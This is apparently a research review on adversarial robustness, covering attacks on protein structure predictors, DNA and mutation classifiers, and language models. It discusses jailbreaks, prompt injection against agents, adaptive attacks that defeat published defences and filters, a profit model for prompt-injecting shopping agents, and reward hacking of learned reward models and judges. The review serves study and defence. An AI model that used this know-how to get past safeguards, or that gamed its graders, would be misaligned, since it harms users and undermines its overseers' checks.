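Root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) is usually measured in ångströms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a metre. Because it squares the distances between corresponding residues, large distances count heavily. Suppose two predictions for a protein of 100 residues agree exactly on 90 of them but place the other ten, a loose tail, 30 Å apart. The RMSD is √(10 × 30² / 100) ≈ 9.5 Å, which would suggest a completely different structure. The Global Distance Test (GDT) is less sensitive to such outliers. It averages the percentages of residues whose two positions lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of each other, which gives 90% here.

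An attacker also needs a measure of how much the sequence has changed. The early attacks used BLOSUM62, a table that scores each pair of amino acids by how readily one replaces the other in evolution. The size of a change is the score for pairing the original amino acid with itself minus the score for pairing it with its replacement. Replacing leucine with the similar isoleucine gives 4 − 2 = 2, while replacing tryptophan with glycine gives 11 − (−2) = 13.

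### Small changes that moved the prediction

Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, attacked RoseTTAFold by changing five residues, with a total substitution penalty of at most 20. The predicted structure moved by 0.119 to 34.162 Å, depending on the protein. By comparison, the structures of natural proteins that share only half their residues typically match to within about 1 Å. However, the proteins whose predictions moved furthest tended to be the ones RoseTTAFold had predicted badly before any change, with a correlation of 0.917. The attack may therefore have identified predictions that were already wrong more often than it made good predictions worse.

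In *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked AlphaFold by randomly sampling permitted changes to five residues and keeping whichever changed the prediction most. They call this a black-box attack because it uses only the model's output, although the Go researchers would call such access gray-box. Over 111 proteins, the average GDT between the original and altered predictions was about 34%. They also proved that finding such an attack is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but random sampling was evidently enough to find effective attacks.

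The journal version, *Exploring The Predictive Capabilities of AlphaFold Using Adversarial Protein Sequences*, no longer claims that AlphaFold is vulnerable to these changes. It adds a measure that allows for parts of a protein swinging relative to one another, and by that measure AlphaFold appeared to have preserved the folded regions. Much of the apparent damage may have resembled the loose tail in the example above.

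Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *AF2-Mutation*, misled AlphaFold2 with only three changes to a protein's sequence, using replacements, insertions and deletions of residues. They used an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them and retains the better ones. With 32 candidates and four generations, the search took fewer than 200 predictions per protein. They scored the results with lDDT, which compares distances between nearby atoms and so changes little when a whole part of the protein moves relative to the rest. On its scale of 0 to 100, the score fell by 10.76 points on average and by up to 46.61. With replacements alone, the average fall was 4.4 points.

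To save time, Yuan and colleagues ran the search for this attack with a patched copy of AlphaFold's original alignment, which gave an average loss of 33.28 points. About two-thirds of that loss disappeared when they rebuilt the alignment by searching the databases again with the altered sequence, as an ordinary user would.

A few mutations can also change a protein's real fold, so a prediction that changes after a mutation is not necessarily wrong. *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2* describes two designed proteins that differ by a single residue but fold into different shapes. Only two of AlphaFold2's five predictions for one of them were correct. Such pairs are rare, as Jha and colleagues point out, but an attack that tries many sequences and keeps the most disruptive one might find them. Yuan and colleagues suggest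 using their method to locate residues important to a protein's structure.

The measurements in these studies can't show whether a prediction was wrong. Jha's and Alkhouri's teams compared predictions with other predictions, and Yuan's team compared predictions with the known structure of the original protein. To find out, someone would have to make the altered protein and measure its structure.

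### Damaging changes that left the prediction alone

Structure prediction models can also miss a real change in a protein's structure. *Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?* (Makhatadze) describes a version of the protein U1A in which four residues were changed because of a miscommunication. It had at least twice as much helical structure as normal U1A, and its molecules joined in threes, while normal U1A molecules stay single. AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold all predicted structures within 1 Å of the normal one. This is only one protein, but the evidence of the error comes from experiments rather than from another model's prediction.

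*Adversarial Attacks on Protein Language Models* had already described both errors. A model's output can change sharply after changes that hardly affect a protein, and it can stay almost the same after changes that ruin one.

The second error matters for drug research because many drugs work by binding to a protein. Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with the molecule bound to it, called the ligand. AlphaFold 3, the best known, places about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their true position on a standard test, even when it isn't given the binding site, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

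Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether co-folding models had learned why molecules bind. They made large changes that should alter the answer, unlike the small ones in an ordinary adversarial input. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Several positively charged residues hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. They replaced all 11 residues that touch ATP and ran AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the altered protein. They also used physics-based simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in the binding pocket.

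| Residues in the binding site | What the models predicted | Simulated chance that ATP is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All four placed ATP roughly correctly, with errors from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) | 61% |
| All glycine, the smallest amino acid | All four kept ATP in much the same position | 42% |
| All phenylalanine, which is bulky | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom kept ATP fully inside the pocket; the others shifted it but still favoured the pocket | 0% |
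| Each replaced by an amino acid of very different size and polarity | All four kept ATP in the pocket, in some cases with overlapping atoms | 0% |

The glycine test is weak evidence of an error because the simulation also left ATP in place fairly often. The last two tests are much stronger evidence, although they rely on the simulation rather than a laboratory measurement.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor that none of the models had trained on. Three models placed the inhibitor correctly and still placed it there after every change. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had misplaced it from the start. The team then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. In its high-confidence predictions, the ligand was in its original position 78% of the time before the changes and 42–52% of the time afterwards. AlphaFold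 3 therefore responds to ruined binding sites, but much less often than it should.

Changes to the ligand gave mixed results. When the team attached methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks its bonds with an enzyme, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket after the first group. Masters and colleagues count this in Chai-1's favour, but in their own simulation glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one added group and 6% with two, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it too early. Chai-1 hardly moved ATP when the team gave its tail a positive charge, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the most strongly charged version.

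Masters and colleagues suggest that the models receive nearly the same input before and after the mutations, because a database search with the altered sequence probably returns the same related proteins. If so, the alignment that protected AlphaFold2 from much of Yuan and colleagues' attack may also keep the model from detecting mutations that really damage a protein. Relying less on the alignment could then help the model detect that damage but make it more vulnerable to the attack. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ESMFold uses no alignment and still got U1A wrong.

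### Follow-up work in 2026

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing replacements that should do the most damage. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for proteins made of a single chain. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as the threshold for high confidence. AlphaFold 3 was similarly unresponsive to mutations in 15 proteins that can switch folds, even though the team targeted the regions known to cause the switch. ESMFold's predictions changed after far fewer replacements, but Feldman and colleagues do not settle whether the new predictions were correct.

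Natural proteins that share 60% of their residues usually have similar structures, partly because evolution has removed changes that would have ruined those structures. AlphaFold 3 learned from natural proteins, so it may have picked up this regularity without learning what makes a fold stable. The regularity fails when someone chooses mutations to damage the structure, much as KataGo's judgement of groups failed when an opponent deliberately built rings. None of these predictors learned through self-play, so their errors suggest that self-play is only one of several ways a model can learn a rule that works on ordinary cases but fails on cases chosen to break it.

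Memorisation is only part of what co-folding models have learned. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled rare structures that Boltz-2 can generate without changing the inputs, then compared them with experiments. The range of shapes followed physically reasonable trends but was biased towards the crystal structures near the training data.

Other researchers are using such failures to test and train models. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Predictions of Mutation-Induced Fold Switching*, Felbinger, Carillo and colleagues (2026) measured which folds a set of mutant proteins adopt, so that developers can check predictions against the measurements. At the Lorne Proteins Conference (2026), researchers described mutations that make AlphaFold mispredict a structure. They plan to use these mutations to develop a network that handles fold-switching proteins more reliably, which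 is similar to adversarial training.

### Models that classify DNA and mutations

In *GenoArmory*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) attacked five DNA models: DNABERT-2, two versions of the Nucleotide Transformer, GenomeOcean and HyenaDNA. They used 26 datasets, with tasks such as recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. Two of the four attacks, BertAttack and TextFooler, come from research on language and substitute pieces of the sequence. PGD uses the model's gradients, and FIMBA alters the features that most influence the model's answer.

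On average, BertAttack removed 99.00% of the models' accuracy, TextFooler 94.72%, PGD 39.09% and FIMBA 37.10%. These are relative losses, so a model that was right 80% of the time would be right less than 1% of the time under BertAttack, compared with 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

These figures assume that the correct answer stays the same when the DNA changes. Swapping a word for a synonym often preserves the correct answer, but changing a single letter of DNA can greatly affect its function. Luo and colleagues found that the attacks often hit biologically important regions, which they take as a sign that the models have learned meaningful features. But a promoter altered in such a region may no longer work as a promoter, in which case the model's new answer would be right.

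The defences worked mainly against attacks they were designed for. After training on TextFooler's examples, HyenaDNA kept 84% of its accuracy under TextFooler, up from 12%, but less than 1% under BertAttack. Storing a model's numbers less precisely, which developers do to save memory, reduced DNABERT-2's loss of accuracy under TextFooler from 92% to 20%, but hardly helped a Nucleotide Transformer against BertAttack.

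Zhan and Moore (2025), in *SafeGenes*, attacked models that separate harmful from harmless mutations in patients with inherited heart disease. These models, which include ESM1b, compare how plausible the normal and mutated sequences look. The simplest attack changes the embedding e, the list of numbers into which the model converts a sequence:

e′ = e + ε · sign(∇L)

Here L is the model's error, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and ε sets the size of the change. Zhan and Moore measured the damage by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random harmful mutation above a random harmless one. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. For diseases of the heart muscle, they report a fall from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another. For disorders of heart rhythm, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.78. In a second attack, they placed numbers in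 front of the sequence, tuned to make harmless mutations look harmful, which caused modest further losses.

An altered embedding does not necessarily correspond to a real mutation. Anyone who can change numbers inside a hospital's model could probably also change its answers directly, so *SafeGenes* is better evidence of the models' sensitivity than of a practical threat.

An outsider might find it easier to corrupt the training data. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an attack that falsified the training labels for mutations in one region of BRCA1, a gene that doctors examine when assessing cancer risk. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.849 to 0.415, which is worse than guessing, but it still worked fairly well on another region of the gene. Unlike an adversarial input, this attack changes what the model learns and needs no access to the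 patient's data.

Duan and Zhang tested 11 models in *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*. One of them, CryoDRGN, which reconstructs a molecule's shape from many noisy microscope images, held up well against a calculated attack. Its resolution stayed at 3.50 Å at all three reported strengths, perhaps because it combines so many images. It did much worse when the researchers simply shifted the images, with a resolution of 64.66 Å at the highest setting.

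### Designs that exploit the predictor

For protein models, the most persistent attacker may be a well-meaning design program. Tools such as BindCraft start with a sequence, use AlphaFold to estimate how well it will fold and bind, and adjust it to improve the estimate. The calculation closely resembles an attack:

attack: choose S′ close to S to maximise the change in the prediction

design: choose S to maximise the predictor's confidence

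A sequence can score well because it would work or because the predictor overrates it. The more sequences the design program tries, the more chances it has to find one that the predictor overrates. A similar problem arises when developers train a language model to score well on a learned reward model. The tests on CDK2 suggest how this could happen with proteins. If a predictor keeps the ligand in the pocket whatever the surrounding residues are, its scores do little to help the design program choose the right residues.

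Feldman and colleagues write that AlphaFold-based programs can produce sequences that are predicted to fold well but fail in the laboratory. Cells may not make the protein, or it may misfold or not work. Because proteins fail for many reasons, the failure rate alone would not show how often the program had exploited the predictor. A better test would compare designs tuned to raise a predictor's score with equally high-scoring sequences from a method that never used that predictor. If the tuned designs failed more often, exploitation would be the likely cause.

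One remedy is to score the finished designs with another predictor. In *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute*, Didi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worried that they had relied on AlphaFold2-type models both to create training data and to judge the results, so they repeated the evaluation with RosettaFold-3 and Boltz-2. The overall success rates varied with the predictor. This check helps only if the predictors make different mistakes, but all four models that Masters and colleagues tested shared the mistake of keeping ATP in a pocket that should have expelled it.

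Physics-based scoring is a more independent check. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designed binders. Physics-based scores helped identify which designs bound, beyond what the predictors' confidence could do alone. Duan and Zhang found that in one antibody-design pipeline, AlphaFold 3's confidence stayed high and steady while the calculated binding energies varied widely.

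*AI Growing Pains Reach Scientific Labs* (RPI, 2026), published by Makhatadze's university, reports similar advice to check predictions in general with simulations of how the molecules move. But a program that also optimises the physics-based score can exploit the errors in that score. Developers would do better to keep at least one check out of the optimisation and test the designs in a laboratory.

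### Computed changes and trained adversaries

The attacks on structure predictors, DNA classifiers and weather models all compute or search for a change to the input, whereas the Go researchers trained an adversary. Yuan and colleagues' evolutionary search comes closest to the Go approach because it works by trial and error, without using AlphaFold's internals. However, it starts from scratch for each protein instead of learning a strategy that carries over to the next.

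These attackers had little need for a trained adversary, because a structure predictor gives a single answer instead of playing out a game, and a few hundred attempts may be enough to make it fail. But a trained adversary could reveal a general weakness, like KataGo's with rings, which separate searches can't. Researchers could train a program to propose mutations for thousands of proteins, reward it whenever the predictor gets the result wrong, and test it on proteins that were not used in training. If it succeeded on those, the weakness would be general, and people might be able to recognise and describe it.

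The difficulty is computing the adversary's reward. The rules of Go determine who has won, but finding out how a mutated protein folds usually takes laboratory work. The adversary would have to learn from the few measured mutants, such as those of Felbinger and colleagues, or from simulations. If it learned from simulations, it might learn to exploit their errors instead of the predictor's.

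## What the imbalance means for the security of advanced AI

After nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo, Tseng and colleagues concluded that the balance seemed to favour attackers. Language models are the obvious place to check whether this holds outside games, because developers increasingly deploy them as agents that read email, browse the web and run code for users.

Attacks on language models take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to give help its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else puts instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model then works against its user. Most of these attacks are adversarial inputs, though some researchers now train an attacker against a frozen target, much as Wang and colleagues did in Go.

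### Why either side might have the edge

An attacker needs to find only one weakness, so the defender has to fix all of them. Suppose a system has 100 separate weak points and its developer has a 99% chance of fixing each one. The chance that none is left is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The developer also has to settle on a defence before release, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like, as happened each time KataGo's developers patched it. Finally, a swindler who fools one bank clerk has to start again with the next, but an exploit that works on one copy of a language model works on every copy, because they all share the same weights.

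Ordinary software has these problems too, yet banks rely on it because defenders also have advantages. A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls who can use it. It can detect an attacker's failed attempts and close the attacker's account before an attempt succeeds. It can also patch every copy at once, so having identical copies helps the defender as well as the attacker. Before release, the company can run its own attacks on the model, with full access to the weights and no limit on queries.

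Several layers of protection help the defender because an attacker has to get past all of them. If each of three layers stops 90% of attacks, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% get through. But this assumes that the layers fail independently, and an attack that gets past one may well get past the others.

As with KataGo, developers lose most of these advantages when they publish a model's weights. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore keep a dangerous capability out of reach for less than a year.

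### When an attack pays

A simple cost model shows how these advantages interact. It is an illustration, and the numbers in the example are invented. An attack pays when

G · p · N > F + c · N

where G is the gain from each success, p is the success rate and N is the number of times the attacker uses the attack. F is the cost of finding it, and c is the cost of running it once.

Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 finding a prompt injection that makes shopping agents send money to the wrong account. It works 5% of the time, earns $50 when it does, and costs $0.50 to try. Each attempt then makes an average profit of $2 ($50 × 0.05 − $0.50), so the attacker recovers the $20,000 after 10,000 attempts. If the attacker can make 100 attempts a day against each company that uses the agent, an attack on a single company takes 100 days to break even.

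| Companies using the same agent | Success rate | Time until the patch | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | one year | $53,000 |
| 1 | 5% | 30 days | −$14,000 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 30 days | $5,980,000 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 2 hours | about −$3,300 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 30 days | −$20,000 |

A patch after 30 days is fast enough to protect one company, but far too late if 1,000 companies use the agent, because the attacker then breaks even in less than two and a half hours. Lowering the attack's success rate to 1% protects any number of companies, because each attempt then earns the attacker no more than it costs.

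Real success rates cover a similar range. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the invented prices above, an attack with a 0.5% success rate would never be profitable, while one with an 8.5% success rate would break even after about 5,300 attempts.

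However, these rates include all the failures on the way to a working attack. As in Go, finding an attack is harder than using it, and a real attacker would reuse only what had worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which about 3% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. When the researchers tested models on a selected set of attacks, a single try produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. Ten tries produced nearly all of them in most models.

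The 2026 competition had a prize fund of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 per attack. Real attackers could not count on such a low price, since many participants presumably worked for little or nothing. Participants could also read the conversation leading up to the attack, which real attackers can rarely do.

In the cost model, attackers behave like businesses. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon may need only one success and may be willing to spend everything they have. Against such an attacker, fast patching matters less than making the attack hard to find.

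### Larger models

FAR.AI also studied whether language models become more robust as they grow. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks involved classification, such as recognising spam, where it is easy to check whether an attack has changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

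Greater size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack almost always fooled the smallest model but fooled a model with about 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On spam, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than a model less than one-fiftieth that size.

Adversarial training worked better. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. But attackers could keep up at a lower cost. Let D be the computing power that the developer puts into adversarial training, and A the computing power an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. Howe and colleagues found roughly that

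A ∝ D^s, with s < 1

If s were 0.5, a developer who doubled D would make the attacker spend only 41% more. If both sides doubled their spending, the attacker would succeed more often.

As the models grew, the curve shifted in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation, because the leading models are far larger than any they tested. But the comparison may understate the compute attackers need. The researchers computed a new attack for every input, so an attacker would need that compute each time, while the developer runs the training only once.

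The defence was also less reliable against unfamiliar attacks. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack to a different part of the input, the larger models resisted it if the change was small, but no model reliably did so when the change was large. KataGo had the same problem when its adversaries changed the shape of their rings.

How much a model's size raises the computation needed to attack it depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. It argues that defenders should make attacks cost more than they are worth, which applies the cost view to language models. Between Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the computation needed rose 20-fold for a computationally intensive white-box attack but only 2.8-fold for a lighter one. Much of the 20-fold rise arises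 because a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computation to run. Even the more intensive attack took only 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics chip to try on 200 harmful requests.

Other evidence suggests that robustness comes mainly from work aimed at it. In Davies's data, general capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and Dziemian and colleagues also found a weak relationship. AISI found that the expert time needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, which Davies describes as a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

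At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, that increase raises the cost of finding a jailbreak from about $33 to $1,400. This is a real improvement, especially since few people have the skills of AISI's testers. But $1,400 would not deter a well-funded attacker, and AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested.

### Longer reasoning

KataGo can search for longer before it moves, and some language models can write out more reasoning before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent on a task. In one test, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked passage controlled by the attacker, who won if the model gave a particular wrong answer. In another, the model looked up a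 fact on a web page that contained planted instructions.

As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks usually succeeded less often, and in many tests the success rate approached zero, even though the models had no training against these attacks. KataGo gained much less from extra search and still lost most of its games to the cyclic adversary.

Longer reasoning did not always help against requests for harmful information. Attackers sometimes worded a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules, and human graders often disagreed about whether an answer had broken them. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law correctly but doesn't settle what a vague law means.

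Clear rules are not enough for robustness either, since KataGo is vulnerable even though the rules of Go are clear. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and proposed that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. This may explain KataGo's weakness, because rings were rare in its training.

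*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When the attacker had access to the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, so the protection depends partly on whether the developer exposes those steps.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

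In Go, each defence looked strong until someone trained a new adversary against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

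One defence, which involved training a model on examples of prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2%. An attack adapted to that defence succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks also got past separate filters that looked for malicious text, succeeding more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against a fourth. Adding more filters did not solve the problem, because they were neural networks with similar weaknesses. This undermines the calculation that treats three layers as independent.

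Nasr and colleagues also recruited more than 500 people to attack the defences. On a selected set of cases, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. Proponents of the special-case view emphasise the enormous amount of practice that KataGo's adversary needed, but people can find attacks on language models with far less.

The study does not show what the attacks would cost a criminal, because the researchers deliberately allowed themselves a lot of computing power. They argue that a defence which a cluster of graphics chips can break in a day lacks the security of good cryptography. That is true, but on the cost view such a defence could still be adequate where a successful attack is worth less than renting the cluster for a day.

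Work from 2026 has not reversed the imbalance. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested six defences that act on a request before the model answers it. Overall, they did not reduce the attackers' success, and in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. In longer conversations, the average success rate was 42%, and attacks succeeded even against the four models that had refused all attacks sent in a single message. Some researchers have started to test defences against attackers that adapt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for example, uses an attacker that revises each attempt after reading the model's reply.

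### A game in which defence looked easier

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) reports a result that favours defenders. It used a game called Gandalf, in which an attacker tries to extract a secret password from a language model. The game has seven levels of protection, and the higher levels check the attacker's request, the model's reply, or both. Another language model wrote programs to attack these defences and used the results to improve the programs.

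The attackers beat the first six levels but never the seventh, which combined the checks from levels three to six. A request disguised well enough to pass the checks on requests usually led to a reply that failed the checks on replies, and attacks whose replies passed generally began with a suspicious-looking request. The layers worked well together because getting past one made it harder to get past another. This was apparently not true of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

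Dharna and colleagues then had the language model write new defences, which also had to answer harmless questions so that they could not win by refusing everything. Within ten attempts, the model produced defences that stopped all 18 attackers in the test, even with the simplest method, which gave it no feedback on its results. They suggest that writing code to close a known loophole is easier than finding a new one.

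However, the 18 attackers did not adapt to the new defences, and neither did the original adversary that KataGo's ring training stopped. The failure at level seven is better evidence for the defender, because the attackers there received feedback and tried again. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote those attacks, and Dharna and colleagues expect more capable models to beat the level.

A password is also unusually easy to protect, since a program can check every reply for it, whereas nobody can write an equally simple check for dangerous advice. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model itself eventually failed, and the strongest held for about 250 rounds of a 500-round attack. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter's design matters, though, because in Gandalf the best attackers typically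 got past a simple search for the password about 70% of the time.

### Training against a learned judge

A developer can create an adversary without meaning to. People can't grade the millions of answers that a language model produces in training, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then train the language model π to maximise

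(average score from the reward model) − λ · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the language model before this training. The KL term, as in regularised self-play, penalises moving away from it, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Training a language model with a reward model closely resembles victim-play, with the language model as the adversary and the reward model as the victim. The reward model is frozen, and the language model can submit as many answers as training allows. An answer that the reward model overrates can earn the same reward as a good one. If overrated answers are easier to find, training will favour them, just as protein design programs can favour sequences that a predictor overrates.

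Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in 2022. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. When they optimised answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the rating from the large model rose at first and then fell. They called this over-optimisation. For a method that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the change in the large model's rating followed

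R = d · (a − b · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance, and a and b are constants. Quality peaks at d = a / (2b). Beyond d = a / b, the answers are worse than before the optimisation began. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Developers have better control here than in most contests with an attacker, because they can stop training early, or collect new human ratings of the answers that exploit the reward model and retrain it. On this argument, a weak reward model mainly makes training more expensive, because correcting it takes more human ratings. The argument is convincing as long as people can recognise the bad answers. It is weaker for long pieces of research or code that people can't reliably check, because their ratings may contain the same mistakes as the reward model's scores.

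The same problem affects safety testing. Nasr and colleagues warn that the learned classifiers used to judge whether an attack succeeded are open to attack and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score should measure. They therefore checked all their attacks by hand. Zaremba and colleagues found that a learned grader agreed perfectly with people when it only had to check whether the model had produced a particular word. Developers need learned judges more for harder questions, where they are less safe to rely on.

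A system can exploit a judge that isn't a neural network, as the Go adversary did by stalling until the move limit.

### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

The rules of Go define everything an attacker may do, but nobody can list every sentence, image or document that someone might give a language model. A test of a language model therefore can't establish what share of possible attacks it has covered. However, a company can change the rules of its own system, while KataGo's developers can't change the rules of Go. If an agent has to ask its user before making a payment, for example, fooling the agent is no longer enough to get the money. In the cost model, this requirement reduces both the success rate and the gain.

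A Go game also has a clear winner, so a 60% win rate means the same thing in any study. In most scenarios of the 2026 competition, by contrast, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. A learned judge scored the concealment from 0 to 10, and Dziemian and colleagues set the pass mark at 7, based on experience from earlier competitions. A different mark would have given different success rates, so results from studies with different judges are hard to compare.

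KataGo's adversaries trained against a frozen program, while companies can keep updating their language models. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. A company watching those attempts could have started patching after the first few. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that change while the attacker is still learning.

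An updated model isn't always more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of the Tulu 3 model from successive stages of its training. An attack that takes little compute succeeded within ten tries on 50% of harmful requests after the first stage of instruction training, and on 90% after the last. They also compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra safety training. One attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, so a developer who tested only that attack would have thought the new version safer, but another attack's rate rose from 36% to 67%.
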